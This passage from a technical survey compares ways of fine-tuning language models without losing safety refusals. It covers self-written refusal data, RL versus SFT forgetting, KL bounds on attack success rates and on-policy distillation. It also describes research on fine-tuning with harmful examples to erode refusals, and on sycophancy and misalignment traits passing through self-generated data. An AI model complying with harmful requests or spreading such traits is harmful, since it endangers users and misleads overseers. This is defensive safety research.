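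The method relies on a starting copy that can recognise harm even when it normally complies. The copy could usually refuse when told to. The classifier rejected 4.84% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful prompts and less than 0.5% of those from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

### Why another model's refusals require a larger change

Lee and colleagues support the method with an argument about KL divergence. Take one prompt, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that the starting copy's response passes the safety filter. Let $p_0^+$ be the distribution of the starting copy's responses that pass. If $q$ is any other distribution of passing responses, from any writer, then

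$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0)=-\log\alpha+D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0^+).$$

The left side is how far the model has to move to reproduce the training data exactly. The first term on the right is the least it must move to give only responses that pass. The second, the excess KL, is how much further it must move to give those responses in different proportions from the starting copy's. It is zero only when $q$ equals $p_0^+$.

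Suppose the starting copy complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses in one wording 15% of the time, and refuses in a second wording 5% of the time. Training it to give only its own refusals, in the same three-to-one mix, results in a KL divergence from the starting copy of $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.61. If it is instead trained on the refusals of a teacher that uses the second wording 90% of the time, the divergence rises to 2.56, although the teacher's responses are just as safe.

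ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse can change the mix of wordings. If the starting copy then used the first wording for 63% of its refusals and the second for 37%, the figure would be 1.64, still well below the teacher's. But the instruction could change the wording much more, and Lee and colleagues prove an advantage over a teacher only when the change is small enough. On harmless prompts there is no extra instruction, so the model's own filtered responses are always the closest choice.

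The argument also covers only the prompts in the training data. Self-written responses can require less change on those prompts, but the argument doesn't establish that this will preserve reasoning or safety on others. As a rough check, the researchers measured how predictable the safety data were to Qwen3-1.7B before training. The model's own data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 safety examples written by a larger model.

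### Self-written and teacher-written safety data

The main experiments compare ThinkSafe with several methods, including training on STAR-1 and on SafeChain, a set of 40,000 responses written by DeepSeek-R1. ThinkSafe uses SafeChain's prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench and the average accuracy on four tests of maths and science reasoning.

| Model | ASR before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Reasoning before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
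|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% | 58.6% | 56.6% | 40.4% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.7% | 47.3% | 37.4% | 28.7% | 64.9% | 60.9% | 65.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 43.7% | 33.7% | 9.6% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.2% | 24.4% | 9.1% | 76.1% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 67.3% | 59.3% | 62.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 52.2% | 57.3% |
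| R1-Distill 7B | 57.0% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 40.2% | 69.2% | 69.3% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 52.3% | 44.5% | 21.3% | 27.1% | 67.7% | 64.1% | 64.5% | 67.6% |

ThinkSafe had the lowest attack success rate of these methods on six of the seven models, and no model's reasoning score fell by more than a point. It also caused little over-refusal, with models refusing at most 6.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Training on STAR-1 raised the refusal rate to 22.4% for Qwen3-0.6B and 12.0% for the 8B R1 model.

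These comparisons don't isolate the effect of who wrote the data, because only ThinkSafe's writer was instructed to refuse and DeepSeek-R1 is not an especially safe teacher. The instruction was essential, since training a model on its own responses without it did not make the model safer. In one control, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt without the instruction and kept the prompt only if all five passed the filter. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of being kept, so the training set consists mostly of prompts that the model already handles well. Qwen3-8B's safety average, which combines three ASRs with the over-refusal rate (lower is better), was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on these data, and 4.5% with ThinkSafe.

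In a fairer test, the researchers gave both Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill 1.5B the instruction, had each write a dataset, and trained each on the other's. The R1 model's safety average improved by 14.3 points after training on Qwen's data, compared with 8.0 points after training on its own. But Qwen's data also made its reasoning worse, and Qwen's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points after training on the R1 model's data. Two larger models also reasoned worse after training on each other's data. So a safer model of similar size can write more effective safety data, and the clearer advantage of self-written data is that it preserves the model's other abilities.

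Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and graded the harmful-request tests, which could have made ThinkSafe look better than it was, but filtering with a different classifier gave almost the same scores. The method also worked on larger models. For Qwen3-32B, the safety average improved from 19.7% to 5.6% (lower is better), while reasoning stayed nearly the same.

Writing the data in advance also saves time. On Qwen3-0.6B, generation and training took about three hours in total, while on-policy self-distillation took 37 hours to reach a similar level of safety.

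ThinkSafe tests whether self-written data can restore refusals in models that often comply with harmful requests. It doesn't test whether those refusals survive later training on an ordinary task, so its results can't be pooled with the evidence on self-rewriting.

### SHARD: more helpful answers to sensitive questions

Self-written data can also make a model less cautious. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that sound harmful but might have a legitimate purpose. The model rewrites each prompt to express that purpose, then revises its original response to serve the purpose safely. The researchers then run SFT on the original prompts, paired with only the revisions that a judge model rates as more helpful than the original responses. For example, Llama-3.1-8B first refused to describe how people of a particular race typically dress, then revised its refusal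 into a cultural overview with caveats.

The researchers also had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, write the revisions, to compare the effects of training on its revisions and on a model's own. After training on its own revisions, Llama-3.1-8B gave a more helpful response than the original model on 89.7% of test prompts and a less helpful one on 9.1%. With the larger model's revisions, the figures were 83.4% and 16.3%. Phi-4 and two Qwen3.5 models showed similar results. The judge compared each trained model with the original and not with the other trained model, so the results give some evidence, though indirect, that a model can learn as much from its own revisions as from a stronger model's.

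Neither source of data consistently helped the two Mistral models. Mistral-7B often repeated the pattern of its original response when asked to revise it, so its own revisions contained little to learn from.

The judge rated most of the trained models' responses as no more harmful than the originals. In a separate test, Llama-Guard-3 classified between 91.5% and 100% of the responses as safe, depending on the model. These are tests of helpfulness on sensitive prompts, not of how well safety survives training for another task. (The SHARD paper also says that the method by Yang and colleagues needs a frozen teacher's token probabilities. It needs only rewritten text and ordinary SFT.)

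### Knowledge, formats and alignment that rewriting can't supply

A model can't correctly rewrite a solution that is too hard for it, even when given the answer. When Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite human solutions, 91.2% of the commonsense answers passed the final-answer check, but only 73.7% of the GSM8K solutions and 24% of the algebra solutions did. They trained only on the responses that passed. The procedure by Yang and colleagues would instead keep the original solution whenever a rewrite failed, so with a similar pass rate, about three-quarters of the algebra data would be unchanged. Rewriting therefore offers the least protection on hard problems, where the model has the most to learn.

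Dropping the examples the model fails to rewrite avoids training on unfamiliar text, but the model can't learn from those examples. Training on the roughly 240 algebra rewrites gave 19.6% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for human solutions to the same problems and 20.6% for the full set of 1,000 human solutions.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on ECQA answers that it had generated by itself, keeping only those with the correct final choice. Its accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 68.0% after training on the human explanations. Many of the generated answers had reached the correct choice through poor reasoning, which is easy to do on a multiple-choice test.

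Outside maths, there may be no final answer to check. Yang and colleagues print one rewrite, about taking part of a Python list, that wrongly describes `a[-2]` as returning the last two elements. It returns only the second-to-last one. SFT would teach this error along with the familiar wording. Running code or using a judge model could catch some of these mistakes, but that adds another system whose errors affect the data.

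Rewriting can also remove the format that a developer wants to teach. In one OpenFunctions example, the prompt specifies a function call as a single string, and the dataset's response contains only that string. Llama-2's rewrite adds a heading and a paragraph of explanation. The extra text might help preserve the model's usual style, but it would be a problem for software designed to receive only the function call.

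One compromise is to correct the model's own response instead of rewriting someone else's. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 change only the mistakes in Mistral's solutions. Training on the corrected solutions gave 31.4% accuracy on algebra, about the same as training on GPT-4's solutions (30.2%), and the corrected text was more familiar to Mistral. Correction can supply some missing knowledge, but GPT-4 often failed to fix the errors, and Ren and colleagues did not test whether training on the corrected text preserves safety.

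Rewriting harmless answers can preserve a model's existing refusals, but it doesn't teach a model to start refusing. The starting model's faults can also carry over, as they can with an anchored loss. ThinkSafe can strengthen refusals because its instruction elicits behaviour that the model already has in some form. Lee and colleagues warn that this may not work for base models without safety training.

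The results on the three R1-Distill models, which started from base models, are consistent with that warning. After ThinkSafe, their HarmBench ASRs were still between 27% and 53%, while those of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were below 10%. Size also matters, since Qwen3-0.6B remained at 40%. For the 8B R1 model, training on the teacher-written examples in STAR-1 lowered the ASR more than training on the model's own responses did, but it also reduced reasoning accuracy by about three points.

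## Why a model's own outputs change it less

Self-rewriting makes the training responses more familiar to the target model. In the extreme case, the target model samples the responses itself, without a reference answer. A short calculation shows that SFT on such responses doesn't, on average, change the model.

### The average push is zero

SFT moves the parameters along the gradient of the training response's log-probability. If the target model wrote the response, the average of that gradient over everything it might have written is

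$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so training on one response takes probability from the others. When each response appears in the data as often as the model writes it, the gains and losses cancel.

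Suppose a model has two possible responses to a prompt, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and a single logit $z$ controls the choice, so that $p(A)=\sigma(z)$. Training on A pushes $z$ by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and training on B pushes it by −0.9. With the model's own samples, the average push is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, because B pushes nine times as hard as A but appears a ninth as often. If an outside dataset always shows B, the average push is −0.9. In general, the average push is A's share of the data minus the model's probability of A.

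A model's own samples therefore move it systematically only if something, usually selection, makes the training data differ from what the model would write. If a developer keeps only the responses that pass some test, their average gradient is the gradient of $\log P_\theta(\text{pass}\mid x)$, so training raises the chance of passing. The passing responses appear in the same relative proportions as in the model's own writing. An outside writer would use different proportions, which the model would also have to learn. The model's own samples lose this advantage when only one response can pass. If B is the only correct answer, the filtered samples are all B and the push is −0.9, the same as with the outside dataset.

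Extra context, such as the reference answer in self-rewriting, can also upset the balance. Sampling settings can too, because a developer who always takes the most likely response gets only A, which pushes $z$ by +0.1 and makes the model more predictable. Dividing each response's loss by its length upsets the balance slightly, because it gives each token of a short response more weight and so nudges the model towards shorter responses.

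The result holds only on average. A single sample in the example pushes by either 0.1 or −0.9, and a batch of 100 typically leaves a random push of about 0.03. Over many updates these pushes can add up. The company Thinking Machines also met this problem when it trained a model on the model's own samples. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in models trained on text generated without any preference for particular animals. The models' probabilities of naming those animals still moved, in no consistent direction, and they moved most for animals that a model already named often. Small random changes to the logits would produce this pattern, since the same change moves a probability of 0.1 much further than a probability of 0.001.

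### Correct answers that still do damage

Text from an outside source can cause large changes in a model even when the text is correct. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared SFT data with model-generated text, token by token. In the generated text, the model had either given the token a high probability or spread its probability over many possible tokens. The SFT data also contained many tokens where the model had put most of its probability on a different token. Those tokens produce very large gradients, and leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. However, some of them presumably also carry what the developer wants to teach.

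Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that differences in wording alone can make a model forget. They analyse a simple classifier in which every prompt has one right answer out of two, such as yes or no, and each answer has several equally acceptable wordings. The teacher always answers correctly but may prefer some wordings. One part of the model's parameters determines the answer, and another determines the wording.

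Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both push a model toward the right answer, but SFT also teaches it the teacher's preferred wording. RL rewards any wording of the right answer, so a model that starts with no preferred wording never develops one.

Those preferences can lead to wrong answers because the classifier outputs whichever wording has the highest score. Suppose the teacher always words "yes" the same way but splits "no" evenly between two wordings. On prompts like those in the new task, SFT raises the score of the teacher's "yes" wording without raising either "no" wording as much. If the right answer is only narrowly "no", the classifier can then output "yes". Liang and colleagues prove that, for a limited period of training, SFT causes errors on both the old and new tasks, while RL causes none.

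The proof applies only to a starting model that makes no mistakes and has no preferred wordings, and no real language model meets these conditions. It also uses exact averages instead of samples for both methods. Still, it gives a reason to expect training on perfectly correct data to cause harm, and helpful openings learned from ordinary tasks might displace refusals in a similar way.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

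Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a single quantity that would predict how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They used both SFT and RL for each task, with the same prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT responses for maths, and GPT-4o wrote them for chemistry.

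For RL on the language tasks, the researchers used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question, then makes the better-than-average ones more likely and the others less likely. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured forgetting on unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following.

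The comparison used the best trade-offs between new and old skills that each method achieved across dozens of models trained with different settings, so a single badly chosen learning rate can't explain the results. RL improved the new skill and hardly changed the old ones, while SFT weakened the old ones as it improved the new one. The effect was sharpest in maths, where even small gains came with a large loss. Larger Qwen models, with 7B and 14B parameters, showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on the chemistry questions.

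The KL divergence from the starting copy to the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this closely in a small network that classified images of handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The network had also learned to classify clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. One SFT version used the training label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

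Across hundreds of runs, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and measures of change in the network's activations explained 52% to 55%. For the language models, the fit with KL was weaker but still fairly strong, at 71%. Weight movement predicted forgetting poorly here, although Kim and colleagues had found that models whose weights moved further tended to comply with more harmful requests.

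The network was small enough for the researchers to test the idea directly by calculating, for each image, the mixture of correct labels closest to the starting network's output. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. RL therefore has no special protection against forgetting in this setting. It usually finds a solution near the starting network, and SFT can do the same if its training responses are close to what that network would produce.

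Unlike SFT, RL trains a model on its own fresh samples and also teaches it which answers to avoid. Either difference could explain why RL changes the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A version of RL that trained only on the model's correct samples behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, trained on correct and incorrect answers from other models, behaved much like SFT. Training on the model's own samples therefore seems to matter more than training on incorrect answers.

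Their theoretical argument uses the same fact as Lee and colleagues' defence of self-written refusals: of all the distributions that are always correct, the closest to a model is the distribution of its own correct samples. RL repeatedly moves the model a step towards that distribution and samples again. Under certain conditions, this process ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting copy.

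Neural networks don't generally satisfy those conditions, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem also puts the trained model first in the KL divergence, while the best predictor of forgetting puts the starting copy first. This made little difference in the digit experiment, where the theorem's order explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

### Four sources of training responses

Chen and colleagues compared more sources of data and included safety tests. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) or Countdown (a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target). They used either GRPO or SFT, with the SFT answers coming from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the starting model, or the model being trained, which regenerated its answers at the start of every epoch.

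After training each model on one task, the researchers tested it on the other two, on MATH, and on two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The table gives the results for the two largest models in percentage points. "Drop" is the average decrease in score on the other tests, so a negative value means an improvement.

| Model | Training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
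|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT on the 70B model's answers taught precise instruction following better than GRPO did, but it damaged other abilities far more on every task.

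SFT also weakened general instruction following. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.6% before training. After SFT on the three tasks, it was 23.5%, 11.6% and 0.0%, while after RL it stayed between 41.2% and 43.1%. The model that scored 0.0% had probably started to treat every request as a puzzle.

Besides using different data from SFT, GRPO penalises departures from the starting model and compares answers within a group. Removing the penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler RL method without the group comparison, always learned less than GRPO but in most cases forgot similarly little. Chen and colleagues conclude that sampling fresh responses is the main protection against forgetting.

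The paper reports the safety scores only as part of the average drop, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of how far they fell for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on MMLU. An average drop of 38.5 points over five tests is 192.5 points in total. The model can't have started above 74.8% on IFEval or 39.6% on Countdown, because other runs raised those scores by 25.2 and 60.4 points. If neither safety score had fallen, the MATH score would have had to fall by at least 78 points, but the model solves only about half of MATH before SFT. So SFT very probably lowered the safety scores, by an average of 13 points or more. This estimate doesn't show whether the model complied with more harmful requests or became worse at responding in some other way.

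GRPO's average is less informative about safety. An average change of nearly zero across five tests is consistent with safety surviving, but it could also result from a gain in maths offsetting a loss on one safety dataset.

### A model with two humps

The usual account of KL divergence predicts the opposite of these results. SFT minimises forward KL, which penalises omissions, so it should preserve old behaviour. RL corresponds to reverse KL, which lets a model concentrate on a few good responses and drop the rest. To explain the discrepancy, Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves on a line. The target distribution has a large peak near −3, representing old knowledge, and a smaller one at 3.5, representing the new task.

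If the model's distribution is a single hump that starts over the old knowledge, the model can learn the new task only by moving that hump away. By the time its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9 (1 is complete overlap), its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL, which agrees with the usual account.

A language model can already do many things, so it may be better represented by a distribution with two humps, one over the old knowledge and another at 0.5, some way from the new task. With this starting point, reverse KL moved the second hump to the new task and left the first nearly unchanged. Forward KL stretched the second hump towards the new data and took probability away from the first, which reduced the old overlap by 0.12.

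The samples explain the difference. For forward KL they all come from the new task, so nothing in a batch represents the old knowledge. For reverse KL they come from the model, and three-quarters of them initially fall under the old hump, where the model is already roughly right. (The main text describes the reverse KL as measured against the new hump alone, and the appendix describes a target that includes both. Only the second gives the model a reason to leave the old hump in place.)

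Protection is easier in the simulation than in practice, because each hump has its own parameters, while a language model uses the same weights for maths and refusals. When the researchers moved the new task further away, reverse KL also began to damage the old hump. A model's own samples offer less protection when the new task requires something the model almost never does.

### Why one fixed batch isn't enough

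Chen and colleagues tested whether sampling from the starting copy once and running ordinary SFT gives the same benefit. They drew five samples per prompt and kept every correct one. For the two smallest models, the table gives the average drop on other tests in percentage points, followed by the KL divergence from the starting copy.

| Model | Training task | Own answers, fixed | 70B model's answers | GRPO |
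|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 6.9 (KL 52.4) | 26.2 (KL 61.1) | 1.6 (KL 2.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 34.6 (KL 39.3) | 28.9 (KL 48.4) | 0.3 (KL 4.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 25.3 (KL 796.7) | 24.2 (KL 1254.7) | −0.6 (KL 70.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 (KL 25.0) | 6.2 (KL 47.8) | 0.6 (KL 1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 (KL 3.0) | 11.9 (KL 9.2) | 0.5 (KL 0.4) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 (KL 896.1) | 29.5 (KL 846.6) | 0.9 (KL 34.9) |

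In three of the six comparisons, a model lost more from training on its own answers than on the 70B model's. This is consistent with the zero-gradient result, which applies to fresh samples. An unlimited, unfiltered batch from the starting copy would also be harmless, because whenever the model drifted away from that copy, the average gradient would move it back. But a real batch contains only a few texts for each question. SFT keeps making those texts more likely and every other wording less likely, even after the model reliably answers the question.

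With fresh samples, learning on a question stops once all of the model's answers to it are correct, because the filter then removes nothing and the average update is zero again. In GRPO the update is exactly zero, since no answer in the group is better than average.

Training settings also contributed. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for SFT on a model's own answers, the model forgot less but never learned the task as well, even with ten epochs instead of two.

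Regenerating the answers at the start of each epoch worked much better. On IFEval and MMLU, the two Qwen models trained this way were at least as accurate as when trained on the 70B model's answers, and they forgot at most slightly more than with GRPO. SFT on answers saved from an earlier GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO. Developers may therefore not need to sample new answers for every update, which is the compute-heavy part of RL. But they still need a way to check the answers, and the model must already get some right.

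### When distance or authorship misleads

The table also weakens the claim that KL divergence determines forgetting. GRPO has the smallest divergences and the smallest drops, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the run with the larger KL divergence forgot less. Across all the runs in the table, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52.

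The correlation may be weak partly because it pools the tasks, even though the Countdown divergences are many times larger than the rest, and partly because each divergence was estimated from only 100 examples. Neither reason fully explains the reversals within a task. A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) had a similar result using a different measure of distance. Two runs drifted almost equally far from the starting model, but the one that learned from a teacher's guidance on its own attempts retained 95% of its earlier performance, while the other retained 83%.

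Another study casts doubt on how much it matters who wrote the training text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities on text written by either the teacher or the small model itself. They varied the writer, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate separately. In the main Llama experiments, scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, whoever wrote the text. At a rate five times higher, scores fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, with only modest differences between writers. With forward KL, the models learned the task just as well at the lower rate.

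This agrees with the evidence that gentler training preserves safety, but it doesn't overturn the results on SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate, and SFT still caused more forgetting. SFT treats the written token as the only right one, while training on a teacher's full probabilities gives credit to every reasonable alternative. The forward KL gradient at each position is proportional to the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities, so it is zero where they agree, even on text the student would never have written. The teachers also came from the same model families as their students, so their text may have been fairly familiar.

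### Distance on maths prompts and refusals on harmful ones

A small KL divergence can guarantee that refusals survive, provided someone measures it on the right prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves a bound for any score between 0 and 1. Applied to the attack success rate (ASR) on a set of harmful requests, it becomes

$$\big|\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}\big|\le\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{harmful}}\Big[\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\Big].$$

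If the divergence is 0.02 on every harmful request, the ASR can change by at most 20 percentage points. The standard inequality behind such bounds gives a tighter limit of 10 points. At a divergence of 0.5, the first bound is 100 points, which any change would satisfy.

*RL's Razor* measures the divergence on the new task, so it gives no such guarantee. A model could stay close to its starting copy on maths problems and change a great deal on requests for malware. *RL Forgets!* (2026) makes this objection to the KL penalty in ordinary RL, arguing that the penalty can prevent forgetting only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones. Only experiments can show whether a model that changes little on the new task also changes little elsewhere. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K with a wide range of settings and found that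 scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, though larger models lost less.

In the most direct study of RL and refusals, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful or sensitive prompts. They report that RL on maths and coding, with automatically checked answers, improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety. Under their theory, reinforcing rewarded responses to a given prompt leaves the overall chance of a safe response unchanged if how likely each kind of response is to earn the reward is unrelated to how likely it is to be safe.

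That theory can't explain why RL would be safer than SFT, because it assumes training can adjust the responses to each prompt separately. On that assumption, SFT on maths couldn't affect refusals either, yet it does. The experimental results could also have other explanations. Other groups had trained the two SFT models in the comparison, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker, on their own reasoning data, while Cho and colleagues trained their RL models on GSM8K. Some of the other RL models started from base models, which have little safety training to lose. A cleaner test would train separate copies of one safety-trained model on the same prompts, using SFT on fixed answers, SFT on regenerated answers, or RL, then report ASR and over-refusal for each.

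### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether small faults grow when data is regenerated from one round to the next. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and superstitious optimism, and then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. With SFT, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. Growth was rare and sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one case, a trait grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples but almost disappeared with 26. When the models wrote and learned from free-standing documents instead of chat responses, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

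Each round of SFT restarted from the original model, so errors could carry over only through the text. That may be why these results are more reassuring than the earlier ones on recursive self-distillation, where the same model kept changing.

Traits did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues used DPO and continued training the same model. In each round, the model's latest outputs were the preferred responses and the original model's outputs were the rejected ones. The zero-gradient result helps explain this growth. At the start of a round, the preferred responses are the model's own samples, so their gradient averages to zero. The rejected responses push the model away from the original model, so each round adds to the earlier change.

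*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that predicts some of a dataset's hidden effects on a model without fine-tuning the model on it. For data that would give Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a liking for pandas, the method predicted a rate of 23.2%, while checks based on keywords or meaning predicted zero. The actual rate after training was 63.4%, so the method detected the effect but greatly underestimated it. On two other models, it took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of a LoRA fine-tuning run.

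## Letting a teacher score the model's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the target model writes a response and a teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each position, so the target model gets feedback on every token of its own text. SFT also gives feedback on every token, but usually on text the model didn't write. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, but checking the final answer gives only one score for a response that may have hundreds of tokens.

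### One token, step by step

For each prompt $x$, the target model samples a response $y$. The teacher reads both and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. It writes nothing itself. The loss then compares the target model's probabilities, $p_\theta$, with the teacher's, $q$, usually through the reverse KL divergence:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

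After an update, the target model writes new responses, so the data stay on-policy.

If $D$ is the divergence at one position, a training step changes the raw score of token $v$ in proportion to

$$p_v\left(D-\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}\right).$$

Suppose the target model is choosing the first token of its response to a harmful prompt from only three possible tokens. The last three columns show the push on each token's score under reverse KL, forward KL, and SFT on a refusal that starts with "I".

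| Token | Target model | Teacher | Reverse KL | Forward KL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.72 | −0.65 | −0.70 |
| "I" | 0.20 | 0.90 | +0.62 | +0.70 | +0.80 |
| "Here" | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.09 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

All three losses lower "Sure" and raise "I". They differ more when the target model almost never refuses. If it gave "I" a probability of 0.001 and "Sure" 0.899, forward KL would raise "I" by 0.90, but reverse KL would raise "I" by only 0.01 while raising "Here" by 0.20. Reverse KL is therefore much better at strengthening a refusal that the target model sometimes produces than at introducing a new one.

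The same calculation applies at every later position. If the target model has already written "Sure, here are the steps", the teacher may give high probability to a word like "But", which begins a refusal. Ordinary refusals in SFT data never cover this situation, so on-policy distillation could make safety training less shallow.

When the teacher and the target model agree exactly, the gradient is zero on every token of every sample, whereas with SFT on a model's own samples, the gradients cancel only on average.

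### Where the teacher comes from

The teacher can be another aligned model, which may contain knowledge the target model lacks. The developer needs access to the teacher's token probabilities, and the two models may split text into different tokens.

The starting copy can also be the teacher. It can't teach the target model anything new, but its scores can move the model back towards its earlier behaviour after training on something else.

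A third option is to give a copy of the target model extra context, such as a worked solution or a safety policy. The target model sees only the original prompt, so training teaches it to behave as if the context were there. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation.

### Restoring old behaviour and learning from demonstrations

In *On-Policy Distillation*, Thinking Machines (2025) ran SFT on a model's own samples, and the model's instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. A fixed teacher limits the drift that comes from finite batches, because its probabilities stay the same and training keeps moving the model back toward them.

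The company also used a model's starting copy to repair it after fine-tuning. Training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 45%. When chat prompts with responses by the original Qwen3-8B made up 30% of the data, the score was 79%. The researchers then ran on-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. IFEval recovered to 83%, and accuracy on questions about the company rose from 36% to 41%. The model therefore regained most of its instruction following and kept its new knowledge, though the experiment didn't measure refusals.

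In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the original model as a teacher to restore refusals. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. They then trained the damaged model to match the original model's probabilities on harmful prompts and its own pre-repair probabilities on database queries. With a minimal prompt format, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 61.9% to 20.1%, close to the original model's 18.6%, and query accuracy stayed at about 60%. Despite the title, the published algorithm takes its text from a fixed dataset and has no step in which the model being trained generates text. The result therefore supports using the original model as a teacher, but it isn't evidence for on-policy data.

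*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation to teach new tasks. Its method is also called SDFT and, like self-rewriting, shows a copy of the model an example response. The copy then supplies next-token probabilities at each step of the target model's own attempt, rather than rewriting the example. This taught new skills and knowledge better than SFT on the same demonstrations and caused less forgetting. One model could also learn several skills in sequence.

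A copy can only teach what it can learn from the example in its prompt. Li, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeSteer* that such methods rely heavily on this ability. A model that can't follow a difficult proof will teach it poorly, even with the proof in its prompt. Self-rewriting has a similar limit on hard problems.

### A copy with instructions to refuse

Most studies of on-policy distillation for safety train a model that often complies with harmful requests to refuse them. They measure how much safer the model becomes and how much reasoning ability or helpfulness it loses, but not whether the refusals survive later training on an unrelated task.

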